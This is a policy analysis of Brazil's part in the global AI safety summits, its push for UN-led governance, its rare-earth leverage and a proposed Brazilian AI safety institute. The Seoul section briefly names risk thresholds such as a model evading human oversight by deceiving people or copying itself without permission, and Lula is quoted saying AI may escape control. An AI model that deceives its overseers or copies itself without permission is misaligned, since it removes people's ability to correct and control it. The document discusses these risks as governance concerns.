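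The best reply is that concentration is a danger in itself. A company or government with sole control of a very powerful system could use it against everyone else, and outsiders would have little means of checking it. The BRICS statement makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The leaders said that AGI in the hands of a few actors could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence". They also called for human oversight and for countries to address "both immediate and long-term risks". The statement's concerns can therefore include the dangers that the Bletchley Declaration describes, but it sets no tests or limits for the most capable models.

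The testing plans made at Bletchley give some support to the Brazilian government's case that AI governance is about inequality. No Latin American or African government was among those that planned to test advanced models together. If those tests matter as much as the summit's hosts believed, access to safety information is also unequal, and Brazil has a good reason to object that is unrelated to market share.

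Lula has also worried about loss of control. In a speech in Mato Grosso do Sul in June 2026, he called AI a monster. The headline of Jornal de Brasília's *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle* (2026) reports him saying that it "will" escape human control, while *Lula alerta para risco da IA* (Emilio, 2026) reports that he said it "may". He made the remark at a domestic event, and it is hard to connect to any particular policy.

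UN rules could in principle deal with both inequality and dangerous models, but the UN negotiates slowly. When Lula addressed the General Assembly in 2024, members had just adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. He said its difficult approval showed "the weakening of our collective capacity for negotiation and dialogue", according to the official text of the United Nations' *Discurso de abertura da 79ª Assembleia Geral da ONU* (2024). If he was right, the UN probably can't agree on rules fast enough for models that developers replace every few months. That is a reason for Brazil to work through smaller groups as well, if it can get into them.

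### What Brazil can bargain with

Lula's own foreign policy adviser, Celso Amorim, has acknowledged the problem of leverage. "Neither Latin America nor Europe is leading the artificial intelligence race," he told a security conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026, as reported in The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*. He saw the United States and China as the two poles, and wanted Brazil to draw capital and technology from both, work through BRICS, and treat Europe as a natural ally on regulation and ethics.

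Amorim also argued that the UN alone would not be enough, because without several centres of power, strong countries can use international organisations to serve their own agendas. This position is more careful than asking for the UN to take charge, but it makes Brazil's case depend on partners whose interests differ from its own, such as India. Rafael Zanatta, director of Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that Prime Minister Narendra Modi's industrial policy was closely aligned with what the United States wanted. India had joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on AI supply chains, while Brazil was not part of the talks. The declaration from the New Delhi summit mentioned neither the UN nor multilateralism.

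Rare earths, the minerals used in chips and batteries, are Brazil's most tangible asset. Brazil has the second-largest reserves after China, and Amorim said that strategic considerations should prevail over economic ones in exploiting them. But China controls about 91% of global refining, and Brazil had only one mine in production. Lula has offered access to any investor willing to refine in Brazil, and his government was promoting a bill offering US$5 billion in tax credits for domestic processing. Until Brazil has that processing capacity, its reserves are more likely to lead others to court it than to make them change their AI rules.

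By some measures, Brazil is the world's second- or third-largest user of ChatGPT, according to Jornal de Brasília. That fits the government's picture of a country that consumes AI made elsewhere, but it also gives Brazil leverage over foreign developers. Brazil could require them to obey its rules in order to reach its users, without owning a frontier model or persuading the General Assembly. To do that, it would need a law with a regulator able to enforce it.

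## What Brazil did at the later summits

After Bletchley Park, governments held three more summits in the series, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The series has little formal structure. Zanatta (2025), in *Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto de IA de 2026*, compares the meetings to a "diplomatic fair" that each host government runs largely as it likes. The subject therefore changed with the host, from dangerous models towards economic development, and Brazil sent more senior people as the subject changed.

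| Summit | Main subject | Brazil's known representative | Did Brazil endorse the main text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | Not known | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier risks, innovation and inclusion | None known | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and development | President Lula | Yes |

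The pattern fits the government's priorities, but Lula's trip to the New Delhi summit was also part of a state visit to India, so he had other reasons to go.

### Seoul

South Korea and the UK jointly hosted the second summit. Leaders met online on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person the next day. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the European Union. Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the list, though the EU's signature partly covers Ireland. China took part in the ministers' discussions, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, so a country could attend without signing.

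The ministers took up the question of how dangerous a model has to be before it needs special safeguards, which Bletchley had left open. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. A model might cross one by giving real help to a group trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also recognised that each government had a role in setting up frameworks for frontier models in its own jurisdiction. This was more specific than the Bletchley text but no more binding. The severe risks they named did not include cyberattacks like the one on the hospital in the earlier example.

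There is no known official explanation for Brazil's absence from the list of signatories. The UK Government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), also leaves out Brazil, but it omits eight countries that did sign, including Chile and Mexico, so it does not prove that Brazil stayed away.

The hosts probably invited Brazil, because CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from an American think tank, reports that they used the same invitation list as at Bletchley. Brazil may have declined to sign because it disliked the text. It preferred to work through the UN, and a promise about frontier models could have looked premature while the Senate committee was still rewriting the bill. But the ministers stressed "the importance of multilateral discussion", cited a UN Security Council resolution, and devoted a third of their commitments to inclusion, such as help for developing countries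 to design their own AI. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all signed.

Seoul may simply have been a low priority for Brazil. CSIS notes that attendance was down at the summit, which the hosts treated as a "mini summit". Brazil was chairing the G20 that year, with AI on its own agenda, and the government was dealing with severe floods in the state of Rio Grande do Sul that month. This seems the most likely of the three explanations, but nothing on the record confirms it.

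The leaders' session produced a second arrangement without Brazil, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate their work. These were the same governments that had made the testing plans on the second day at Bletchley, and their statement refers to that session. It laid the groundwork for a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU also signed the leaders' main declaration. Brazil therefore signed none of Seoul's three texts.

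### Paris

Vieira represented Brazil in Paris and, as O Mundo Diplomático reported, met his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot. Brazil appears on the French presidency's list of countries that endorsed the summit's statement on 11 February 2025. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) put the total at 58, including China and France's co-organiser, India.

In the Paris statement, the signatories called for AI that is open, inclusive and ethical, for wider access to the technology and for attention to its environmental cost. They also opposed "market concentration", which Lula had criticized since 2023, and supported the global dialogue on AI governance that UN members had agreed to start. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety. But unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the statement has no warning of catastrophic harm, and it includes none of the risk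 thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to discuss in Paris.

Fifteen months after Bletchley, Brazil endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Bletchley's host, the UK, did not sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Of the texts Brazil endorsed at these summits, the Paris statement was the closest to its own diplomacy. But most of the leading developers are based in the United States, so the lack of a US signature limited what the statement could do about concentration.

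### New Delhi

The fourth summit was the first in a developing country. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the full text, which has seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, science, energy use and access to AI resources. Under most of them, the countries "take note" of a voluntary initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for others to copy, or a network of scientific institutions.

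Its passage on safety has little detail. The countries recognise the importance of security and "industry-led voluntary measures", and say that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important. They do not mention frontier models or biological weapons. They call for "multistakeholder engagement" but do not mention the UN or, oddly given the host, developing countries as a group. The Seoul statement, which Brazil did not sign, covered all of these points more fully.

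The United States and the UK endorsed the New Delhi text. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that the United States may support voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global governance of AI. If that is right, referring to the UN might have lost India the American endorsement that France had failed to get, and Brazil's main request was unlikely to succeed.

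#### The reported reluctance to sign

Lula called for UN-led AI governance in his speech at the summit, ANBA reported, so a declaration that ignored the UN put him in an awkward position. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, wrote in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* that this made Lula reluctant to sign, and that Brazil endorsed the text "at the last minute". Görgen names no source, but his professional title is one used for a career in Brazil's federal civil service, so he may have heard it from colleagues. Dias repeats the story but credits it to CircleID, so Görgen's is the only account. There is no known reply from the government.

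The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final text. It did not mention the UN, and the later changes were small corrections of language. If Brazil asked for a reference to the UN during those nine days, it did not get one. Any hesitation by Brazil was brief, because it was on the first list of 88 endorsers, which The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported on 21 February. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, later reported 91 endorsers.

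Brazil praised the event in public, and its ambassador, Kenneth da Nobrega, described the summit as historic for the Global South, according to Devdiscourse's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Lula held a long press conference on 22 February without mentioning the declaration. He said that he and Prime Minister Modi had avoided anything that could cause controversy between them, because he had come "to discuss convergence", according to the transcript in Planalto's *President Lula's press statement and press conference in New Delhi*. The two governments had just set a target of US$20 billion in annual trade by 2030 and signed a digital partnership that covers public digital infrastructure and language models. Refusing the host's declaration then would have hurt Brazil diplomatically, and endorsing it committed Brazil to nothing. That is probably enough to explain the signature, whether or not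 Lula hesitated.

#### What the critics said

Görgen complained that a voluntary text could not change who controls AI. He thought the declaration should have contained measures such as technology transfer, compulsory licensing of models, economic regulation of the largest companies and some limit on taking data from developing countries without paying for it. He also thought it should have warned those countries about borrowing to join an investment bubble. He compared multistakeholder governance of AI to ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, which in his view companies had gradually captured.

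He overstates the point when he writes that the document "strips the United Nations of central responsibility". A non-binding declaration cannot do that, and this one says it complements existing international initiatives. The UN's dialogue on AI went ahead regardless. Lula also had doubts about the UN, saying at his press conference that it could produce "excellent diagnoses" but lacked the remedy.

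Görgen is more persuasive on the US-led pact Pax Silica, which India joined on 20 February as its twelfth member. While almost ninety countries and organisations endorsed principles about sharing AI, a dozen countries were agreeing on minerals, chips and data centres. Members can expect American diplomats to help them buy advanced chips, which Brazil would need to train its own large models. Görgen accepts that staying out is not necessarily a disadvantage in the short term, since members have to align with American export and security policies. Lula's insistence on equal relations with every country would make such alignment difficult.

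Zanatta wrote in his December briefing that India might offer a way of talking about AI regulation that was different from the Global North's and more sensitive to social priorities. But after attending the summit, he told Dias that Modi had treated big technology companies as "essential infrastructure" for new Indian services. 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* contrasts this approach with that of Brazil, which wants rights-based rules and clearer obligations for those companies. Both governments speak for the Global South, but they disagree about the American firms that supply much of its technology.

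Dias adds that Brazilian civil society groups found the declaration too aspirational to be effective. Digital Watch also notes in *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* that India's new charters and platforms joined an already crowded field and might duplicate existing work. Seven months earlier, India and the other BRICS members had warned against a proliferation of governance initiatives.

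#### The meeting with Google

Dias criticizes Lula's meeting with Google's Sundar Pichai, citing a 2025 study that found Brazil's public sector had spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years.

Lula gave a fuller account of the meeting, quoted in IANS's *Digital world returns to its homeland* (2026). He wrote that he had presented the national AI plan and his plan to attract data centres. He and Pichai also discussed the risks of AI for girls and women, and the bill in Congress, including its protections for Brazil's creative industry. By his account, Google offered to deepen the partnership. Lula was therefore seeking investment from Google while telling it about a law it might have to obey, which is a reasonable use of such a meeting. He did not report what Pichai thought of the bill.

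Lula also discussed AI with President Emmanuel Macron of France. Macron invited him to the G7 summit in Evian in June (Verdélio, 2026, *Lula and Macron talk defense, science, tech, and trade*).

### A Brazilian AI safety institute

The arrangements Brazil missed at Bletchley and Seoul became a permanent body in November 2024, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Brazil was not a founding member, and there is no record that it has joined since or set up an institute. Kenya was a founding member despite having no frontier developer, so Brazil's lack of one was not in itself an obstacle.

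Several Brazilian bodies do related work, but none is known to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Inmetro, the national metrology institute, has an AI centre and studies reliability. The data protection authority, ANPD, deals with AI that uses personal data. In 2026 the AI institute of the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (IIA-LNCC) and MCTI organised a workshop in Rio de Janeiro for the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. It was the first of its kind in Latin America, according to IIA-LNCC's *Rio de Janeiro hosted the GPAI Innovation Workshop 2026*.

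In 2025 two Brazilian think tanks proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil. ITS Rio, which studies technology policy, wrote the report with support from CEBRI, the Brazilian Center for International Relations. They chose the name because they thought the first AI safety institutes had concentrated too much on extreme risks and too little on fairness, bias and the benefits of adopting AI. Technical experts would lead the institute, which would adapt existing testing methods and connect Brazilian research centres with one another and with institutes abroad. It would advise the government and companies but would not regulate them.

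The most unusual part of the design is the institute's independence. The existing institutes are all government bodies, whereas neither the Brazilian government nor industry alone would control this one. The think tanks argued that this would prevent capture and encourage people to share information. It could also leave the institute weak, because without legal powers or a minister's support it would depend on the goodwill of foreign developers to see a model before release, and a network of government institutes might hesitate to admit it. Looser structures do have precedents, though. Zanatta describes China's counterpart as a consortium of existing research organisations and India's institute as a hub with several spokes.

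Microsoft paid for part of the report. It sells AI in Brazil and would presumably prefer an adviser to another regulator, so the funding is relevant when judging the proposal. But the think tanks had a separate reason to limit the institute's powers. Congress was already designing a regulator, and they did not want to duplicate it.

The institute's most useful work might be testing models in Portuguese. Ministers in Seoul recognised that safety tests need to account for different languages and cultures, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. A Brazilian institute could check whether a model refuses to help a criminal who asks in Portuguese how to break into a hospital's network. Foreign institutes have less reason to prioritise this. The government is not known to have decided on the proposal.

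### The next summit

Geneva will host the next summit in 2027, according to Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, which argues that civil society should have a larger part in it. Geneva was also chosen to host the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026. In March 2026, *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?*, by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, argued that the New Delhi summit had left out measurable indicators and shared safety frameworks that could guide national regulators, and that the UN forum should supply them. Brazil has not announced what it will ask for at the 2027 summit.
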